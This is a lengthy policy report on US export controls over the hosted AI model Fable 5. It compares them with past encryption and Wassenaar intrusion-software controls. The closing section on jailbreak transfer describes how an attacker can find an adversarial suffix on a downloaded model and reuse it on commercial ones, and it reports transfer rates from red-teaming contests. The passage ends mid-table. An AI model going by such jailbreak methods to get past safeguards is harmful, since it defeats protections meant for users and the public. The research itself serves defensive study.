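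Cremean considered these factors for AI in 2025, before Fable 5 existed. Cremean concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, that agencies had mostly avoided them for this reason, and that any future controls should be narrow. Lutnick's control was narrow in that it covered only two models from one company, but it shut out an extremely broad group of people.

Section 744.22 has no such list of factors. BIS needs only to find an unacceptable risk, and substitutes would matter, if at all, as a reason to think that Fable 5 added little to that risk. The government could therefore avoid the question of effectiveness by relying on section 744.22 alone, but it would then have to explain how a rule about military intelligence in a few countries covers everyone else.

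Congress provided a way to revisit controls that other countries decline to join. The Secretary of State must propose that the international groups that coordinate export controls list any technology identified under section 4817. If a group has not listed the technology after three years, the head of the responsible US agency may decide whether national security still justifies a unilateral control. By then, the controlled AI model would probably be obsolete.

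### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. It alleged that the order went beyond what three laws allow: the 2018 export control statute, the emergency powers statute behind many Treasury sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also made the argument about informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement.

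Legion, an American customer, would have faced a difficulty that Anthropic would not. The order restricted foreign nationals, and Legion lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. The government could have argued that Anthropic's decision caused the harm to Legion.

Anthropic restored access about a week after the filing and Legion dropped the case, so the court never decided whether using a hosted model is an export. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the control, so the dispute could come back, but if the next control is as short as this one, it may also end before a judge can rule.

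### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the question first. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access as well as for exports.

The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary finds that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. A foreign student in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia would seem to qualify, so BIS would no longer need to interpret "deemed export" broadly to cover such cases. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees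 informed of the rules it planned, including their likely economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval.

House members talked mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips, but the bill covers any item under US export jurisdiction. One cosponsor cited access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations" as an example of what it should prevent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, notes that the bill could change how BIS interprets its authority over remote access to AI models.

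The House debate weakens the case for the June letter. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". If he was right, BIS had no power to restrict hosted access five months later. But one chamber's view of existing law does not bind a court. Representative Amo, who also supported the bill, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which would leave BIS free to argue that the law covers it implicitly.

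The bill is not yet law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and it was still awaiting a vote in late July. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the legislation a "meaningful chance" of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. On 4 December, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add language to the defense bill on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. BIS's November rule addresses the same practice and narrows the agency's old advice on cloud services without overturning it. As lawyers and reporters describe them, neither measure would decide whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export.

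## What did export controls on encryption achieve?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the NSA and other parts of the US government had the most advanced methods largely to themselves, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Strong encryption makes it harder for the NSA to intercept foreign communications, so the government classed encryption as a munition. Before 1983, exporters needed a State Department licence for every shipment.

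The Council's committee thought the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent it forever. The second was to let the government see and influence what American companies were building, which it could do because companies needed permission to sell encryption abroad.

Critics of the Fable 5 letter often cite this history. In *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), the security firm LMG Security concludes from it that "the model, like the math before it, is already global". The encryption controls eventually failed, but they probably caused some delay first, and a hosted AI model differs from an encryption program in important ways.

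### The 40-bit limit

An encryption key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, and longer keys are harder to guess. In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade group that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could go through the Commerce Department's easier export process. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

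Netscape responded with two editions of its web browser, Navigator. The boxed edition, sold in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. The internet edition used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans also chose the download because it was more convenient, so a limit aimed at foreigners weakened Americans' encryption too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Americans could swap in a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not bother.

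Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, posted a recording of a Netscape session that used the encryption allowed for export and challenged others to decrypt it. The session was an order to Netscape's online shop under a made-up name. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, decrypted it by trying one key after another. According to his announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995), the search took 8 days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and covered slightly more than half of the possible keys.

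Clayton, a Cambridge security researcher, reports that Doligez tested an average of 850,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys takes about 15 days. Trying every 128-bit key on the same machines would take about 10^25 years, and machines a billion times faster would still need about 10^16 years.

So Doligez had broken only the export edition, not the domestic one. A second group cracked the same session at almost the same time. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in 8 days with a single $83,000 computer. By then the strongest encryption most foreigners could get in an American browser would not stop a determined amateur.

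### Zimmermann and the Clipper chip

Strong encryption was meanwhile available for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for exporting a munition without a licence, but never charged him. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996), a mailing-list post, quotes an audience member's complaint at a talk on the Council's report: "(PGP) is military strength, and it's out there!"

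Prosecuting Zimmermann would not have brought the copies back. The Council pointed out that anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost, so a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit. People could also carry the algorithms across a border in their heads.

The Clinton administration also tried to give the government access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, but few people wanted phones with the chip. Officials then used export licences to promote a similar system called key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain.

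### Three lawsuits over source code

Opponents of the controls argued in court that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violates the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes three cases with different outcomes.

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export encryption source code in a book and on a diskette. The State Department allowed the book but refused the diskette. Karn argued that the refusal was pointless because the algorithms were already widely available abroad. Critics made a similar argument about Fable 5. The judge declined to consider Karn's argument, calling it a foreign policy dispute and "not one into which this Court can or will delve".

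Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success. A federal court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In early 2000, after loosening its rules, the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. LMG Security's reading list credits the case with establishing that source code is protected speech, which overstates its effect because the appeals opinion was withdrawn.

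Peter Junger's case produced a firmer ruling. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he needed licences for the programs, though he could export a textbook chapter containing code without one. He lost in 1998, but in April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court and said the government might have to prove that its rule would relieve a real harm "in a direct and material way".

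If a court applied that test to an AI model, substitutes would matter a great deal, because a control does little to reduce harm when people can get the same capability elsewhere. But a court might not apply it, because Junger and Bernstein wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic keeps its source code and weights secret. The company would need a different argument, perhaps that the model's answers are speech.

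### How the controls ended

The administration relaxed the limits in stages:

- In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop key recovery within two years.
- In 1998 it dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products.
- In January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to non-government users everywhere except seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism.

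The government kept some controls even then. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) lists them in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001): a review before sale, reports after export, and licence requirements for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

Most of the retreat from export controls on encryption came between 1998 and 2000, as foreign competition grew. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials kept many of the old conditions in 1996, gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption policy, and made the foreign availability rules inapplicable to encryption. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says the 1996 move came once it was apparent that nobody could contain published mathematics.

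### The 1999 survey of foreign products

The best-known evidence of that competition is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999), a survey led by George Washington University. The researchers searched the web, trade magazines and mailing lists and found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Of the 805, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany, and at least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The researchers also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

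Americans for Computer Privacy, a group backed by the computer industry, helped pay for the research. The bigger problem is that the survey counted products but not their users. A New York Times article made this point the day Hoffman presented the results to Congress. The article appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed hearing record, *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002).

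Some of the products may also have been poor. The Council had examined brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey and found several insecure designs, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. But the Council did not think American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the quality comparable.

The survey's company examples are more persuasive than its totals. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a report by advisers to the Commerce Department that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign rival win far more business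 than the encryption sales alone. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a product that routed a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit software. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions."

This evidence helped change minds in Congress. Senator John Kerry told the 1999 hearing that he had been cautious about relaxing the controls, partly because he hoped American policy would slow the spread of encryption. He now doubted that the United States alone could control the market, and cited the survey's figures.

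### The case for the controls

In 1996 the Council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American firms accounted for over half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign firms built encryption into ordinary software. A Commerce Department and NSA study that year found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. To get strong encryption, people abroad usually had to find and install a separate program, which most didn't do.

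That was valuable to an intelligence agency, because the NSA could learn something from every message people sent unencrypted, even if a few careful targets used PGP. Supporters of the controls noted that a significant share of traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, although the law let them use any kind they liked, so many foreigners may not have cared. The Council thought both the controls and this lack of interest were responsible. The controls may also have affected Americans, since the FBI told the Council that they "may well have slowed" sales of encryption within the United States.

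The Council also said that the controls could not stop major powers, which designed their own encryption, or some foreign targets that already used systems that were unbreakable for practical purposes. In general, users with more money and more at stake depended less on American products.

The Council's finding and the 1999 survey are compatible, because foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap that the controls left in 1996, and some were doing so by 1999. It seems plausible that the controls caused a delay of several years, though neither study measured one. The Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually and encouraging wide use of encryption, because businesses and individuals needed the protection.

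### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the costs appeared much later. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol that secures web connections, now called TLS, included deliberately weak "export-grade" options to comply with American rules. Some of these options limited the keys that two computers use to set up a connection to 512 bits. (Keys of this type rely on different mathematics and have to be much longer than ordinary ones to be equally strong.)

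The options seemed harmless after 2000, because a browser and a server are supposed to choose the strongest method that both support. Many servers kept the options to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers found two ways to force modern browsers to use them.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attack, FREAK. An attacker who controls the network between a browser and a server asks the server for an export-grade key. The browser never requested one, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then breaks the key, which costs around $100 according to Threatpost, and can impersonate the server.

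When the FREAK attack was announced on 3 March 2015, 26.3% of all secure web servers accepted export-grade keys, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). The share was 36.7% among secure servers with certificates that browsers trust, and 9.6% among secure servers at the million most popular domains.

The second attack, Logjam, exploits a flaw in TLS itself. The server's signed message in an export-grade key exchange does not indicate that it is export-grade, so an attacker can pass it off as a normal one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that most vulnerable servers relied on one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computation on a prime, they needed about 70 seconds to break each connection that used it. The attack worked against 8.4% of the top million secure sites and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

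These percentages count exposed servers, whether or not anyone attacked them. Software makers and server operators share the blame, since they neglected to remove the weak options even though no law after 2000 required anyone to keep them. But the options existed only because of the export rules.

A weakened version of a hosted AI model would be easier to fix than export-grade encryption was. Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifiers on its own servers, while the export-grade options were on millions of machines that other people had to update.

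### Is an AI model like an encryption program?

Cody argues that export controls can work on chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, but not on a trained model, a file that someone can send in seconds. This argument would apply to Fable 5 if its users had the model file, as PGP's users had the program, but they have only hosted access, which Anthropic can withdraw.

A model is also much harder to reproduce than an encryption program. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, and Karn's book printed the code itself. Anthropic has not published what someone would need to rebuild Fable 5, and only a few organisations have the expertise to train a comparable model and can afford the computing power.

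Encryption and AI models also differ in how well a substitute replaces the original. Once a cipher is too strong to break, making it stronger gives its user almost nothing, so a sound 128-bit product from Estonia was as good as one from California. Hacking ability has no such ceiling, so a model that finds most of the flaws Fable 5 finds still leaves its user worse off if it misses the one they need. A long list of foreign products was therefore stronger evidence against the encryption controls than a long list of rival models is against the Fable 5 control.

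The encryption controls worked mainly because ordinary people used whatever encryption came with their browser. They failed to stop determined users. An attacker looking for help with hacking resembles those users, since he is already making an effort and will probably try a second model if the first is unavailable.

Delay may be more useful with AI models than it was with encryption, however. The NSA gained access to messages while the encryption controls lasted, but the delay did not prepare it for widespread encryption. If a control keeps a hacking tool from attackers for a few months, defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the tool would have found. This only works if defenders keep access to good tools.

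The encryption analogy fits open-weight models much better because, as with PGP, nobody can recall them once they are released. The same would be true of Fable 5 if a thief posted its weights online. Unlike PGP, which ran on a home computer, a large model needs costly hardware. A downloaded model also becomes less useful to attackers as maintainers fix the flaws it can find, whereas a good cipher from the 1990s can still keep a secret. But a government that wants to restrict a model's weights has to act before they are public, as it would have had to with PGP.

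## What went wrong with the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software?

In December 2013, the United States and 40 other countries agreed to restrict products that work with "intrusion software", which roughly means software that breaks into a device unnoticed. They were responding to Western companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But they defined this software by how it works, and many tools for defending computers work the same way. The United States took eight years to narrow the controls and adopt them.

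### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The countries reached this agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use items. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's history, CoCom's 17 members agreed in 1993 to disband it. The new group began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42.

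Wassenaar members keep a common list of dual-use items and must all agree to any change. Each country writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* notes that after CoCom ended, no country could veto another's exports. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, describes Wassenaar as essentially a forum for exchanging information.

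The consensus rule makes it equally hard to add an entry or correct a bad one. It also gives Russia a veto over the list, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates as its relations with the West have worsened. By 2024, American and European officials were discussing how to continue without Russia, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

China and Israel have never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel has a large spyware industry, and its law follows much of the Wassenaar list. But *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) reports that Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than the 2013 Wassenaar version.

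### What the 2013 entries covered

After the Arab Spring, journalists and campaigners revealed that companies such as Gamma International, the seller of FinFisher, and Italy's Hacking Team had supplied spyware to governments that abused it. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that Ethiopia had used European products to spy on people in Britain and the United States. France and Britain proposed new controls, according to Learn Export Compliance, a trade website. One of the resulting entries covered equipment for monitoring whole networks and caused little argument, but the entries on intrusion software caused trouble.

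The definition has two parts, and software must meet both:

- Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
- It either extracts or changes data, or alters the normal course of a program so that the device runs instructions from outside.

The entries controlled the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to cover the systems spyware companies sell, not the exploits researchers often use for legitimate purposes.

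The distinction makes sense for a company like Hacking Team, whose customers bought a system for infecting phones and collecting data from them. But penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, also use software that delivers exploits and controls the machines it has entered. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) cites Metasploit, a popular testing toolkit, as an example. The entry on technology was even broader, because explaining how an exploit works also means explaining how to develop one.

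*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argued that the drafters made a basic mistake in trying to judge software by its technical features so that officials would not have to judge anyone's intentions. This approach is common in export control, but Bratus thought it failed for software. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) had supported the aim of protecting dissidents but warned that the wording of the Wassenaar definitions would cause extensive harm to security research.

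### The American proposal of May 2015

BIS's draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. BIS said that the controls covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. It asked for comments on the draft and admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have.

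Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw that lets a stranger take over a home router made by a Korean company. To prove it, she writes a short program that gets past the router's defenses and makes it run a command of her choice. The program meets both parts of the definition, so it is intrusion software. She wants to send the company the program, a description of the flaw, and notes on how she made the attack work reliably.

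The program was not on the control list, and BIS said that a description of a flaw was not controlled either. But her notes look very much like technology for developing intrusion software, so she would probably have needed a licence to send them. BIS might well have refused it, because a flaw unknown to the manufacturer is a zero-day. She could have posted everything on a public website without a licence, since the EAR exclude published information. Under the rule, telling everyone, including attackers, would have been legally safer than telling only the company that could fix the router.

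BIS received almost 300 comments. It later summarised the main objections in *Information Security Controls* (2021): the entries covered more than their drafters intended and put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and the technology control could "cripple" research.

In one of the more concrete estimates, Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Its staff discuss security flaws across borders in emails, bug trackers and meetings, and it had paid more than $4 million to outside researchers from over 30 countries for reporting them. Google also doubted BIS's assurance that information about flaws was exempt. It was predicting the burden of a rule it opposed, but a company with engineers in many countries plainly could not apply for a licence before each conversation.

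Some of the blame belongs to BIS rather than Wassenaar. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, pointed out that the BIS proposal went beyond what Wassenaar required and well beyond Britain's version. By late 2017 every other member had put the 2013 entries into its own rules, according to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped renegotiate them. None of those members seems to have faced as much opposition as the US did.

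### HP and the hacking contest in Japan

The clearest case of actual disruption comes from Japan, which had already adopted the controls. In 2015 HP withdrew from the November Pwn2Own contest there. Researchers at Pwn2Own contests break into phones and browsers. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contests, bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated, and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers.

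An HP manager told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to get licences fast enough for the contest, because each flaw passed from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer during the event. HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice before deciding. It would not confirm the figure, but the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, insisted it was "not a joke". Ruiu said the controls stop "the good guys" and do nothing to "the bad guys".

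The damage did not last. Ruiu looked for another sponsor, and by August 2017 the Zero Day Initiative was advertising a contest in Tokyo with over $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). Wassenaar members did not agree on exemptions for researchers until that December, so the original wording did not make such contests impossible. HP and Ruiu had also found Canada's version of the controls much clearer than Japan's. Uncertainty about the rules seems to have deterred HP more than any refusal of a licence.

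### The exemptions of 2017

The United States dropped its proposal and went back to Wassenaar. In early 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the country would ask the other members to delete the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). From that June, two industry experts advised at the technical meetings: Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware, and Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first programme for paying outsiders to report flaws and by then ran her own company, Luta Security.

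The first attempt to change the controls mostly failed. In December 2016 the members clarified that the controls on hardware and software concerned tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, but they did not agree to the main American requests. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* pointed out that any change needed the agreement of all 41 members. Representative Jim Langevin called the result "simply insufficient" in the *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*.

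A year later the members accepted a compromise that kept the technology control but exempted information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first covers reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, and the second covers giving the people handling an attack the information they need. The members also changed the software entry to exclude products that only deliver ordinary updates.

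Moussouris explained the need for the second exemption in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Defenders in several countries often work together to shut down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and may need to share the attackers' control software. She wrote that paperwork under the 2013 wording could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, by days or weeks. She did not claim that any member had actually delayed it.

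### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

BIS published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule put the intrusion software entries on the control list but added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A licence exception lets a company export a controlled item without applying, as long as it meets certain conditions. Under ACE, the conditions depend mostly on who will receive the item and why:

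- Most recipients in most countries need no licence.
- Government users in a long list of countries, including China, Russia and Israel, generally need one.
- Private users in a shorter list, including China and Russia, need one unless they are disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident. BIS also exempts banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies.
- Nobody can use the exception to supply embargoed countries such as Iran, or if they have reason to know that the recipient will break into systems without the owner's permission.

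The Texas researcher can now email the Korean company. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) covers almost exactly her case and says she needs no licence for the flaw, the exploit or the accompanying notes. But if she sends the same notes to a friend in Seoul who studies routers and has no part in fixing the flaw, the disclosure exemption does not apply. She would have to rely on ACE, or on the separate exclusion for research that she intends to publish.

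BIS received only 12 comments this time, and some still objected. One company said it would have to check whether researchers worked for a government before talking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation across borders. In its final rule of May 2022, BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because Chinese and other government agencies could otherwise get the tools through people acting for them. It did clarify who counts as a government user.

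The burden looks much smaller than in 2015. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing categories that the rule affected, and estimated that 120 would have needed a licence. These figures exclude the new entries, for which BIS had no direct data, and any emails that researchers decide not to send out of caution.

### Did the controls restrain spyware companies?

The controls were originally meant to keep spyware from abusive governments, and there is little evidence on whether they did. Korzak notes that they cover only a small part of the spyware market, that companies can move to countries with weaker rules, and that nobody has systematically collected governments' licensing decisions. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, has tabulated licences and denials by EU states from 2015 to 2022. Even a complete table would not show whether a buyer who lost one seller found another.

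Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, needed a licence from Italy to sell outside the EU, and Italy gave it a general one covering dozens of countries. In July 2015 a hacker published the company's internal emails, which exposed its dealings with repressive governments. Italy withdrew the general licence the following year and made the company apply for each sale outside the EU. The Wassenaar entry gave Italy the power to restrict the company, but Italy used it only after the scandal. The leak had also exposed Hacking Team's source code and customers, so it is hard to say how much losing the general licence hurt the company. The business survived under new owners as Memento Labs.

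Germany went further against FinFisher. Campaigners alleged that the company had supplied spyware to Turkey without a licence, and prosecutors searched its offices in 2020. FinFisher filed for insolvency in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the next year. They could not have brought those charges without a licence requirement. But the investigation came years after the alleged sale, too late to help the people Turkey had spied on.

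The third company, NSO Group, is Israeli, so it sold its Pegasus spyware under Israeli licences and outside Wassenaar. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that several EU governments were among the users. That November the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The listing made it harder for NSO to buy American technology and scared off lenders and business partners, though NSO was also fighting lawsuits from Apple and WhatsApp. The listing did not ban NSO's own sales, and the company stayed in business. American investors bought control of it in 2025.

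These cases are reasonable evidence that governments can hurt a spyware company by singling it out, but much weaker evidence that fewer people were spied on, because Korzak still describes a "burgeoning" market. The US government has since relied more on measures against named parties, including Treasury sanctions on spyware companies and visa bans for people in the trade. Moussouris had already suggested in Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018) that sanctions on misbehaving countries might work better than export controls on software, which she said had proved hard to apply "with surgical precision".

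### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

A government that defined controlled AI models by technique, for example as models that can find flaws and write exploits, would repeat the mistake of 2013. A model has to be able to find a program's security holes to fix them, and maintainers often want a working exploit to test the repair. Moussouris drew this parallel in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

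Lutnick's June letter made a different mistake. It named two products, so it was clear which software it covered, but it barred every foreign national regardless of purpose. ACE is far more selective. Under ACE, an American security company can generally share controlled hacking tools with a Chinese engineer in its California office, as long as the engineer is not acting for the Chinese government.

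The two episodes also differ in when defenders could object. American researchers objected to a draft, and BIS abandoned it before they had to apply for any licences. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, so Anthropic's customers lost access before they could object. The government reversed itself within 18 days, whereas Wassenaar took four years to agree on its exemptions. A control that one government imposes alone is easier to correct, but foreign suppliers are free to ignore it.

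ACE's conditions would be harder to write into a rule for a public AI service. A spyware company has a limited number of government customers and negotiates a contract with each, whereas Anthropic knows little about most of its users. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure depends on whether the recipient is responsible for the repair, and a model usually can't distinguish a user who maintains the code they paste in from one who wants to attack it.

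However, the provider of a hosted model can monitor its users, while a company that sells a hacking toolkit may never learn what the buyer does with it. The provider can therefore restrict people for what they do, even when it isn't sure who they are. ACE's ban on knowingly helping intruders is also meant to restrict people based on their conduct.

Hosted access creates a legal difficulty too. BIS's 2022 guidance says that a security professional who runs penetration testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not exporting it. That client does not operate the software, so the case differs from a foreigner using Fable 5. But four years before the June letter, BIS was still applying its old view of remote software to tools made specifically for breaking into computers.

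Wassenaar would be a poor way to control AI models internationally. Russia is a member and could block a new control, while China, where Kimi K2.7 was developed, is not a member and would not be bound by it. Israel is not a member either, which left a similar gap in the spyware controls, and the Israeli company NSO became the best-known spyware company.

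## Does a jailbreak found on one model work on others?

A jailbreak found on one model often works on another with weaker safeguards, but seldom on one with stronger safeguards. The direction of transfer matters in the Fable 5 dispute because someone who has lost access to Fable 5 can only use a Fable 5 jailbreak on other models.

Transfer became a well-known problem in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated way to produce jailbreaks. Their program searched for a short string of apparent nonsense that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The search needed the model's weights, so it could not run directly on a hosted model. But the strings often worked on models that had not been used in the search. An attacker could therefore find a string in private on a downloaded model and then try it on a commercial model.

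*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the transfer of jailbreaks from one model to another as inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

### How to measure transfer

Researchers usually collect jailbreaks that work on one model, run them on another, and report the share that succeed. That share depends heavily on which jailbreaks they collect.

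Suppose researchers try the same 1,000 prompts on a weakly defended model and a strongly defended one. 100 prompts jailbreak the weak model, 10 jailbreak the strong one, and 8 jailbreak both. The transfer rate from the weak model to the strong one is 8 out of 100, or 8%. In the other direction, it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Both transfer rates come from the same eight prompts, which break both models. A random prompt has a 10% chance of breaking the weak model and a 1% chance of breaking the strong one. A prompt that breaks one model is eight times as likely as a random prompt to break the other, so the transfer rate is 80% onto the weak model and 8% onto the strong one. A high transfer rate onto a weak model is therefore partly a result of that model being easy to break.

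The transfer rate also depends on which prompts the researchers select. If they keep only the 20 that worked most reliably on the weak model, and these include six of the eight that also work on the strong model, the rate rises from 8% to 30%.

The measured transfer rate also depends on how answers are judged, which is usually automated. If a stricter judge finds nothing useful in four of the strong model's eight answers, the original 8% falls to 4%. Errors of this size are realistic. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the judge put the jailbreak prompts' average success rate at 53%, but checking a sample by hand lowered the estimate to 28%. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which overstates transfer.

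The number of tries also matters, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a report on a 2025 competition, gives success rates for attacks that had already worked at least once. With one try per task, they succeeded on 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model, and with ten tries the rate rose to nearly 100% for most models.

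### Results from public competitions

That competition was one of several that the security company Gray Swan has run with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offering prizes for making AI models break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks that had beaten robust models were the most likely to work on other models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

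Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest with 464 participants and 13 models. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on those models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The results also depended on which model an attack had originally beaten:

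| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
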